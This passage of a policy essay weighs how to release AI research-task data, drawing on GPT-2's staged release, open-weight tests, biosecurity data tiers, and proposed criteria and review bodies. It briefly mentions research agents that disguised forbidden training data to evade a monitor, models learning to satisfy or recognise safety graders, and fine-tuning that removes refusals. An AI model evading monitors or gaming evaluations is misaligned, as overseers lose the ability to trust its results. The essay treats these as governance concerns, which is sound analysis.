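The students had wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get it from OpenAI. The Grover team had also found OpenAI's terms of access too restrictive for its research. Shevlane concludes that limiting researchers' access helped undermine the delay, because it gave them a reason to build and publish their own models.

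OpenAI kept the next model, GPT-3, on its own computers. Users sent it text and received its response without getting a copy of the model. OpenAI could monitor use, vet companies that wanted to build products, and cut off anyone who broke the rules. This worked better partly because GPT-3 took over 100 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, so few outsiders could make their own.

### Open weights in 2026

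Developers now face similar decisions about far more capable models, with no agreed rules for how to decide. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. It notes that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework.

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach in which the evidence about a model's risks determines how openly its developer releases it. They argue that developers should open a model only when credible evidence shows that its risks can be managed. The lack of a catastrophe so far does not count, because models keep improving and nobody can take back released weights. This puts the burden of proof on a developer who wants to publish, whereas EFF thought OpenAI should have to justify holding back.

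Thinking Machines, a start-up led by Mira Murati, took a somewhat more permissive approach with Inkling, whose weights it released in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recommends choosing the most open option that the evidence supports, then using each release to inform the next. Thinking Machines tested Inkling and a smaller version in three ways.

The company's own staff first tested for dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, compliance with harmful requests, and harmful responses to text, images and audio in 17 languages. Four outside organisations then looked for problems, including scheming, sabotage and harm to vulnerable users. Finally, the company fine-tuned versions of the models to stop refusing harmful requests, since anyone with the weights could do the same. It repeated the weapons and hacking tests on these versions and found no danger beyond that of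 existing open-weight models.

None of the tests Thinking Machines describes measured how much Inkling could speed up AI research. A developer could follow the same procedure for a set of research tasks and still miss the main reason to withhold them.

Thinking Machines suggests releasing more capable models in stages. Defenders could first use the model through an interface, to give them time to fix weaknesses. Vetted groups could then fine-tune it on the developer's machines, and selected safety researchers could examine its internals. Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning, so it has a commercial interest in the fine-tuning stage. It says it has not yet worked out what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage.

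### Marginal risk

Thinking Machines based its decision on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it.

Marginal risk is the counterfactual effect of a release on harm. If a hundred equally capable models are already available, one more probably adds little risk. The company also considered whether Inkling might make an existing capability easier to use, for example by accepting images or being easy to customise. Two models with the same capabilities can therefore have different marginal risks.

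OpenAI had reasoned similarly in 2019. Readers scored the full GPT-2's text at 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, and the previous version's at 6.72. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to publish the full model. But the version released in May had scored 6.07, so scores had risen by 0.84 since then, over four times the 0.19 difference between the last two versions.

Marginal risk can be misleading when many developers release things one after another. Suppose that each of ten releases makes some harmful activity 3% easier than the one before. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet the activity ends up 34% easier (1.03<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.34). To see the cumulative increase, developers would also have to compare each release with what was available on a fixed earlier date.

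Open releases also help raise the baseline for later ones. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Inkling's final training phase used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Developers now compare new models with a set of open models that includes Inkling.

Research-task data could accumulate in the same way. One new set of environments might add almost nothing to the collections already available, even if all of them together made research agents much better. A single developer has little influence over how much data is available overall, so developers who want limits have a reason to agree on shared ones.

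### Biosecurity Data Levels

The closest existing proposal for controlling training data itself comes from biology. *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026) traces it to a meeting marking the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers at the meeting endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI.

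In February 2026, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. A dataset's level depends on what an AI system could learn from it, and each higher level adds protections to those of the levels below.

| Level | Data covered | Who gets access | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
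| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users of a managed system | Access logs, download limits and alerts for unusual activity |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | People with verified identities | Physical security keys and watermarks |
| BDL-3 | Data on traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | People with approval for a particular use | Secure hosted environments and decoy records |
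| BDL-4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | People who pass screening in advance | Stricter identity checks and records of origin |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would run their code there instead of downloading the data, and staff would check any results before scientists could take them out. Health researchers already use similar systems for patient records. Bloomfield and colleagues would also bar scientists from taking out the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. They acknowledge that large AI training jobs might need special computing clusters to run this way.

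An independent board of experts would set the rules for both private companies and government-funded scientists. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it. Review committees would then have to decide by a set deadline, and scientists could appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues include deadlines because the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data. The rules would cover only new data because older data is already widely available.

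Several experiments suggest that withholding data can weaken a biological model. ESM3, a model of proteins, did noticeably worse on tests related to viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences trained without the genomes of viruses that infect complex organisms, did poorly on some predictions about human viruses.

Other researchers, including some of those behind the proposal, then fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the missing data. The model became better at predicting unseen viral sequences and at a related task. Removing data from one model therefore offers limited protection if people can add it back later. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that the data itself needs protection, which could make it safer to publish the model's weights.

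They also describe the levels as preliminary. If models can learn the most dangerous skills from basic genetic sequences, controls on more detailed data would achieve less, and the levels would need revision. Policymakers would have to test how much each kind of data contributes to these skills before writing precise rules.

### Would the controls have slowed the response to COVID-19?

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) supports the general approach but raises a practical objection. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, 2020, before most governments began an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus enters human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to design vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

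Much of that research would probably have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. The proposal would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how large the outbreak would become, and an expert panel might have needed weeks to meet and decide. Even a modest delay could have held back vaccines and tests.

The objection applies less to the first genome. An unannotated sequence would fall under BDL-1, so vaccine developers would have needed an account on a managed system but not approval for each use. For the more detailed studies, the exception would have to take effect quickly, perhaps automatically when health authorities report an unexplained cluster of cases. Bloomfield and colleagues' guaranteed deadlines would help only if they fell within days.

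Research agents could create a similar emergency. If several companies' agents began to deceive their users in the same new way, outside researchers might urgently need the trajectories. A developer that restricts access could agree in advance who would get the data in such a case, rather than start vetting people after the problem appears.

### How research-task data differs

GPT-3's customers could use the model without having a copy of it. But someone who wants to fine-tune a model on trajectories normally needs the trajectories themselves, and can copy them in minutes. The exception is a hosted environment, which outsiders can use without a copy because their agents send commands to the developer's machines and receive the results.

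Even then, the visitor can record everything the agent does. Fifty attempts at each of 200 tasks would produce 10,000 trajectories, more than half the number Cai and colleagues used to train their models. The developer could limit the number of attempts or, as in a trusted research environment, keep both the visitor's model and the records on its own machines.

Controls also last longer when substitutes are expensive to produce. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) describes a National Academies report that found high-quality biological datasets scarce outside a few areas. Collecting more takes laboratories and specialists. Software can generate research tasks, so most research-task data, like GPT-2, is easier to replace than pathogen data or GPT-3. Records of a frontier company's agents doing its real research may be an exception, because outsiders have neither the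 agents nor the projects.

Dangerous biological data is also easier to separate from ordinary data than data that speeds up AI research is. Thinking Machines suggests that a meaningful share of hazardous biological knowledge comes from particular documents, which developers could leave out without much effect on ordinary uses. Coding data may also improve research agents, so a broad rule would cover much ordinary software data, while a narrow one would leave developers with many alternatives.

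Harm from releasing research-task data is also harder to observe. Between stages of the GPT-2 release, OpenAI could look for propaganda or spam written with the model. With research-task data, the main fear is a general speed-up in AI research, and nobody could tell how much one release contributed to it. Six months without observed harm after a first stage would therefore be very weak evidence that the next stage was safe.

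A developer could get better evidence by measuring the data's uplift before release, much as the work on ESM3 and Evo 2 did for viral data. That measurement would still not show the data's effect on the whole field.

Finally, there is no obvious defender to warn. Thinking Machines wants to give security teams early access so they can fix weaknesses before the public gets a model. A software update can't fix a general speed-up in AI research. The nearest equivalent is to give safety researchers the data some months before everyone else, in the hope that they use the time well.

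### The available forms of release

Six forms of release still make sense for research-task data. A developer can combine them, for example by publishing a sample now and the rest a year later.

| Form | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Full access in the end, and time for tests beforehand | Early use by safety researchers, and some of the data's relevance |
| Samples | Outside checks of typical tasks and trajectories | Rare failures, and experiments that need the full dataset |
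| Environments without trajectories | Testing of agents, and research on how they learn to cheat | Records of how the original agent behaved |
| Hosted access | Experiments on the full data, with monitoring and limits | Researchers' independence, and some of their privacy |
| Vetted access | Freedom for approved researchers to work on their own machines | Newcomers, and control over copies after a leak |
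| Full publication | Every possible use, including ones nobody planned | All control over who uses the data |

**Delay** is the simplest form, but research-task data ages quickly. If models' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will be able to complete tasks about three times as long after six months (2<sup>6/3.6</sup> ≈ 3.2). Many of the withheld tasks may then be too easy to train the best models, so releasing them would be less likely to help the leading companies. The trajectories will also be less useful for studying how current agents behave. A delay loses much of its purpose if someone else publishes a substitute, as the Brown students did about ten weeks before OpenAI's final stage.

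**Samples** let outsiders judge the data's quality and find common faults. They work less well as a first stage of release than GPT-2's smaller versions did, because a small sample can still be powerful, as Lin and colleagues' experiment records were. A developer would have to test the sample before assuming that its size makes it low-risk.

A developer who publishes **environments without trajectories** withholds the part that is easiest to imitate. This mainly slows labs that rely on supervised fine-tuning. Those labs can still pay to run a strong model in the environments and collect new trajectories, if the model provider's terms allow it. Safety researchers can do the same, but the new trajectories will not show what the developer's own agent did.

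**Hosted access** keeps the full data available for experiments and lets the developer stop suspicious use. But somebody has to pay for the machines, and the developer can see what researchers are working on. Researchers might also hesitate to publish criticism if the developer could end their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access to models, partly to remove this pressure. A similar board could manage access to data.

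Security also matters in a staged release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

**Vetted access** gives researchers their own copies and so more freedom, but every copy raises the chance of a leak. If each recipient independently had a 2% chance of leaking the data in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% with 10 recipients and 64% with 50. A small programme is safer but excludes more people, some of whom may build and publish their own version, as happened with GPT-2. Biologists face the same choice with AI tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a proposal from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, to set access to biological AI tools according to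 the level of risk.

Only full publication lets anyone check the data, retrain a model and publish the result without asking permission. It costs the developer little to run and continues to work if the developer loses interest or closes. A developer can move from any other form of release to full publication later, but cannot undo full publication.

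## Which criteria should decide how a given dataset is released?

There seems to be no accepted standard for choosing among these forms of release. Özcan and colleagues found no such standard for open-weight models in July 2025, and research-task data has received much less attention. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no public benchmark yet measures whether agents that run whole research projects help attackers or defenders more.

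The criteria below are therefore a proposal, based on the evidence about uplift, substitutes, safety research and earlier releases. The cut-offs are judgement calls, but making them precise lets two people apply them to the same dataset and see exactly where they disagree.

### The criteria

| Criterion | What to find out | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Rights and provenance | Whether the developer knows where each item came from and may publish it | Check 50 random items. Complete if all have a recorded source, licence and generating model, and none forbids publication |
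| Substitutes | What a competent outside team would need to build data with about the same uplift, starting from what is already public | Easy if it takes under six months and under $1 million, otherwise hard |
| Uplift | How much the data improves a model on unseen research tasks, with the same model and computing power | Small if the whole 95% interval is below 5 percentage points, large if it is all above, otherwise uncertain |
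| Who gains | How long each group would wait for equal data without the release | Developers gain if any lab at or near the frontier would wait more than six months |
| Safety balance | Whether the data helps safety research more than capability research | Favours safety if the gain on unseen safety tasks is clearly larger than the gain on unseen capability tasks |
| Access needed | The least open form of release that would still serve a named safety project | Name the project, the form and the reason a more limited form would fail |
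| Reversibility | What the developer could still stop a month after release | List it: new downloads, hosted sessions, updates, the pipeline |

If all 50 items in the provenance check pass, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the items in the whole dataset have a gap.

The uplift test takes the most work. Kang and colleagues' Curation-Bench provides a template, which keeps the model, training method and tests fixed and changes only the data. For a release test, the tester should also train a second copy of the model on an equal amount of public coding data. The difference between the copies shows what the research tasks add to material that everyone already has. Where the data allows, the tester should try both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and count the better result, since Lin and colleagues' experiment records looked useless until the team used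 the right method.

Luck can easily distort the result. When Kang and colleagues trained a model on ten random selections of the same size, its scores ranged from 31.5 to 32.5, while the better of two published selection methods reached only 33.3. Suppose scores on research tasks typically vary by 3 percentage points between training runs. Three runs with the data and three without would give a 95% interval of about ±6.8 points, which is too wide for a cut-off of 5 points. Ten runs of each would narrow it to about ±2.8.

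Testers should also report each task separately, because an average can hide losses. Cai and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model improved on average, but its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 83% to 54%.

A data mixture that agents use in their experiments needs a different test. The tester can give research agents the same goal and budget, with and without the mixture, and measure how much sooner the agents with it reach a fixed score. A time saving of less than 10% could count as small.

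To work out who gains, it helps to ask whom withholding would delay. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this for open-weight models, and the reasoning carries over to data. Suppose that a group would find a substitute after *m* months on average, with the same chance of finding one in each month. After *t* months, the share of the data's benefit that the group still owes to the release is

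share = e<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup>.

After a year, releasing a dataset adds only 5% of the benefit for a lab that would otherwise wait four months on average for a substitute, but 72% for a university group that would wait three years. Withholding such data would mostly keep it from the university. The result reverses when the people a developer hopes to help find substitutes faster than the people it worries about. In one of Commey's examples of this, release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversary's capability as to the defender's.

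A formula like this cannot be the only basis for the decision, because its result depends on the assumptions. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each policy was best under some of them. Controlled access was best in 8% of cases when the assumptions varied over a narrow range and in 32% when they varied over a wide one.

### An ordered procedure

The cheap questions come first, so that most datasets never need an uplift test.

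1. Remove or replace anything that the developer cannot document or may not publish.
2. Hold back any part that would spoil a safety test in use or teach models to evade monitoring. Offer that part through hosted or vetted access.
3. Look for substitutes. If they are easy to build or already public, publish the rest in full.
4. If substitutes are hard to build, measure the uplift. If it is small, publish in full.
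5. If the uplift is large, work out who gains. If no lab at or near the frontier would gain, publish in full.
6. If such labs would gain, compare safety with capability. If the data favours safety and a named project needs unrestricted access, give safety researchers the data first and publish it in full after a delay.
7. In all other cases, choose the least open form that serves the safety project: a sample, environments without trajectories, hosted access or vetted access. If two forms serve it equally well, choose the one that leaves the developer more to withdraw. If there is no safety project, keep the data private and set a date to reconsider.

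### Who has to prove what

Many answers will be uncertain, and then the outcome depends on who carries the burden of proof. The developer treats an uncertain answer as a reason to publish under a presumption of openness, or to restrict release under a presumption of caution.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, puts the burden on people who want to restrict. They must state in writing:

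- who could misuse the material, how, and at what scale
- how plausible and serious the harm is
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it
- which level of disclosure they chose
- when they will reconsider

If any part is missing, the reviewers have a reason to refuse the restriction. Navaie writes about safety research, where secrecy can itself be dangerous because nobody can check claims that a system is safe. In a pilot survey of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent check of its main claim.

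Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, put the burden on people who want to publish. Researchers with a potentially dangerous result would store it in a private repository, with a time stamp to protect their claim to have been first. They would publish it once another team had published something similar, and could choose to publish after a set time even if nobody had. The main argument for withholding by default is that a developer can still publish later but can't take back what it has already released.

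That argument is strong only if withholding the data keeps the option open. Waiting preserves very little if another team will probably publish similar data within four months, but a lot if nobody else could make the data for years. It therefore makes sense to release data by default when outsiders can easily rebuild it, and to be cautious by default when they can't. A developer who is unsure which kind it has can wait six months to see whether a substitute appears.

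### Five cases

| Dataset | Where the procedure leads | What people are most likely to disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic dataset like ML-AutoResearch | Full publication, after removing items with rights problems | Whether existing substitutes justify adding another |
| Replication tasks like Replica | Full publication of the training tasks, with the test tasks kept private | Whether an outside team could build an equal substitute |
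| Trajectories of alignment research | Full publication, except for records of agents evading monitors | Whether the data favours safety |
| A frontier lab's internal research logs | Hosted access | Who gains, and whether to trust the lab |
| Graders also used in safety evaluations | Hosted or vetted access while in use | Whether secrecy protects a test more than scrutiny improves it |

Outsiders could rebuild the synthetic dataset ML-AutoResearch fairly easily, because Cai and colleagues describe each phase of the pipeline and print many of the prompts they gave GPT-5. Other teams have also found different ways to produce this kind of data. A month later, *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) presented SandMLE, which generates machine learning tasks with only 50 to 200 data samples each. This makes each step more than 13 times faster, which makes reinforcement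 learning practical. Training this way raised the medal rate on MLE-Bench Lite by between 20% and 67% relative to supervised fine-tuning alone.

The rights are harder to settle. The developer would have to link to the source data, drop any tasks adapted from sources whose licences forbid adaptation, and agree with OpenAI on whether it may publish GPT-5's output. Someone could accept all this and still object that each new synthetic collection is used to justify the next one.

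**Replication tasks.** Falck and colleagues generated the Replica tasks automatically but inspected every one by hand. They also paid experts £150 for each of 117 rankings of agents' work, or about £17,600 before bonuses. A competent team could afford this, and several other groups have built replication tasks, including a concurrent collection that covers 65 papers. The procedure therefore leads to publishing the 242 training tasks. The developer should keep the 68 held-out tasks private to keep the test fair. Each task also includes a redacted copy of a published paper, which may need the copyright holder's permission. Releasing a script that redacts the user's own copy instead would avoid much of this problem.

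Someone who thinks that carefully tested grading rubrics are scarce would score substitutes as hard to obtain and ask for an uplift test, which might well show a large effect. Falck and colleagues found that Faraday improves when it works with a stronger coding agent than the one it trained with. A leading lab with the best coding agents could therefore gain more from such tasks than the size of the trained model suggests. In their ethics statement, they acknowledge that automating research may increase the dangers from misaligned AI, and say they chose computer-based tasks that seemed unlikely to cause harm. But training on hundreds of individually harmless tasks can still speed up AI research.

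Suppose a developer wants to release records of alignment research like those of Chen and colleagues' agents, which tried to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models. Running five agents for 48 hours on each problem, at about $4 an hour each, would cost at most $9,600. Anyone with a good commercial model could make similar records, so the developer can release most of them in full. The developer should hold back the records of attempts in which agents disguised forbidden training data to evade the monitor, and offer them to researchers who work on monitoring.

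The decision would be harder if an unreleased frontier model had produced the trajectories. People who think research skill is general would expect the data to help capability research as much as safety research, so they would choose hosted access. Those who think the data's topic matters would share it with safety researchers first and publish it later.

Commey gives a way to judge whether a head start is long enough. If safety researchers turn access into a working defence at rate *μ*, other developers find substitutes at rate *λ*, and the head start lasts *τ* years, then

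chance that the defence comes first = *μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e<sup>−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*</sup>).

Suppose that, on average, a defence takes six months (*μ* = 2 per year) and a substitute takes a year (*λ* = 1). A six-month head start succeeds about 52% of the time, and doubling it to a year raises this only to 63%. Helping safety researchers work faster could achieve more than a longer delay.

Outsiders have no substitute for **internal research logs**. The uplift from releasing them could be large, and rival developers would probably gain the most. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. A company that guards such a model but publishes the logs needed to train a similar one would undo part of that protection.

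Safety researchers have strong reasons to see the logs. California requires large frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Outsiders can hardly check these descriptions without records of what the agents did. Hosted access would let researchers search the full logs for rare failures without taking a copy.

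That access has to be broad enough to be useful. *Autonomous Research Agents* summarises work by Charnock and colleagues, who argue that tightly limited access makes outside evaluators miss more problems. The evaluators should also choose the logs themselves or draw them at random, because a company that chooses which logs they see could hide the rest. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a release of agent-produced research that avoids this problem by including unreviewed drafts, even though some journals may then refuse to publish the work.

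Someone who mainly fears concentrated power might want the company to publish old logs in full. This kind of data ages quickly, so the leading labs would probably learn little from 18-month-old logs. Trailing labs might still learn a good deal, which is why people who worry about careless competitors would object.

**Graders used in safety evaluations.** If a developer trains a model on the same grader that evaluators use to detect research sabotage, a good score becomes weak evidence that the model is safe, because it may have learned to satisfy the grader or recognise the test. Developers should keep such graders private while they are in use, and either let vetted testers run them or offer a hosted service that returns scores. The service should limit attempts, since a lab with unlimited scores could use them as rewards for reinforcement learning.

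Keeping a grader secret also makes its flaws harder to find. Outsiders have repeatedly found loopholes in public tests, so some people would accept a shorter useful life for each test in return for more scrutiny. Owners could allow some of that scrutiny by publishing each grader when they retire it. This would do little harm to current tests, provided that the new graders don't reuse the old ones.

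### Objections

The most obvious objection is that authors would judge their own work. Cai and colleagues' "not applicable" answer on safeguards shows how little a self-assessment can involve. Authors may also be biased in either direction. Commey points out that a company may withhold too much if it earns money from controlled access, or publish too much if it profits from wide adoption. An outside reviewer is therefore useful for decisions to restrict as well as decisions to publish.

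Uplift tests also cost money, though the cost is probably manageable for small models and supervised fine-tuning, since the whole Athanor campaign used about $12,000 of computing power. Reinforcement learning costs far more. Mechanize estimates that a single run on Replica's training tasks would cost about $581,000, and a proper test needs many runs. Testers would have to use a sample of tasks or a smaller model, and the result may understate what a large lab could achieve.

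Rivals could learn which data is worth copying from a test result that shows a large uplift. A developer can limit this by telling reviewers only whether the uplift was small, uncertain or large, but a public decision to restrict the data would still be a hint. Such hints may not matter for long, because rivals with agents like those Kang and colleagues tested could find out for themselves which data works. Those agents matched the best published data-selection methods in the study's comparison within ten attempts, and kept improving on average for up to 50.

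The worry that small releases add up is harder to answer. Developers could measure the accumulated uplift by comparing each new dataset with what was public on a fixed date, but they still wouldn't know what to do about it. Withholding one more dataset achieves almost nothing once good substitutes are public, so developers would have to agree on any shared limits before substitutes spread.

Vetting tends to favour well-known institutions, because a famous employer is easy to check. Reviewers could instead judge the project and its security arrangements, answer by a fixed deadline, and give reasons when they refuse. They could also reserve some places for newcomers and fill them by lottery. Hosted access also helps, because a researcher who never receives a copy of the data does not need an institution's secure computers.

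Finally, an agreement among labs to withhold data might break competition law. A company can generally decide alone what to publish, but US and EU law restrict agreements between competitors that reduce competition, and a pact to keep useful training data from smaller rivals could be seen as one. A safety motive may not protect it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's public-safety defense of its ban on competitive bidding.

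Labs would run less antitrust risk if an independent body published the criteria and each lab applied them separately, without exchanging plans or punishing labs that publish datasets. A binding agreement among labs would probably need a government's approval or a new exemption. IFP's proposed protection for companies that share information about distillation would probably not cover a joint decision to withhold datasets.

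### Who could decide

| Body | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Check rights and substitutes, and record their reasons | They benefit from publishing, or from withholding |
| Conferences | Require a short release statement and send hard cases to reviewers | The data may already be public when they see it |
| Hosting platforms | Offer restricted downloads and record which versions people take | They have little expertise in judging uplift |
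| Funders | Require a review before work starts, and pay for uplift tests | They have no hold over data that companies pay for themselves |
| Government institutes | Test data on frontier models and track accumulated uplift | They can be slow, and other countries may ignore them |

Wasil and colleagues make one of two fairly detailed proposals for the review itself. They recommend a board inside each lab with at least one member from its technical safety, governance and security teams. The members would skim each paper, send only the important ones to a full review, and finish within a set time such as two weeks. Wasil and colleagues expected about 3 to 10 decisions to need the full review at the publication rates of the time. They also want researchers to consult the board before starting a project, because changing course is harder once a paper exists. They acknowledge that staff might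 fear retaliation if they oppose a release that their managers want.

Navaie's committee would be more independent. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert, although a company could sometimes use its own safety team instead of the outside expert. The members would sign a public record of what they restricted and when they will reconsider. Anyone could appeal, and at least half the members of the committee hearing the appeal would have to be new. This appeal process would suit research-task data well, because outsiders could challenge a restriction without seeing the data.

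Most datasets don't need either kind of committee. Authors can check rights and substitutes themselves and publish their answers so that others can correct mistakes. An independent reviewer should review the decision when the authors want to restrict data, or when they want to publish data that has no easy substitute. The authors could then write what Commey calls a release memorandum, which lists the affected groups, the evidence about each group, and the events that would reopen the decision. For research-task data, those events might include a new public substitute or a sharp fall in training costs.

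Conferences can add these questions to their existing checklists, but NeurIPS would also have to accept some restrictions that its current rules discourage. Funders can act earlier, when a researcher can still choose an open-weight teacher, record provenance from the start or set aside test tasks. Only government institutes and the frontier companies could realistically measure uplift on frontier models. An institute such as CAISI could arrange confidential tests with those companies and report only whether the uplift was small, uncertain or large.
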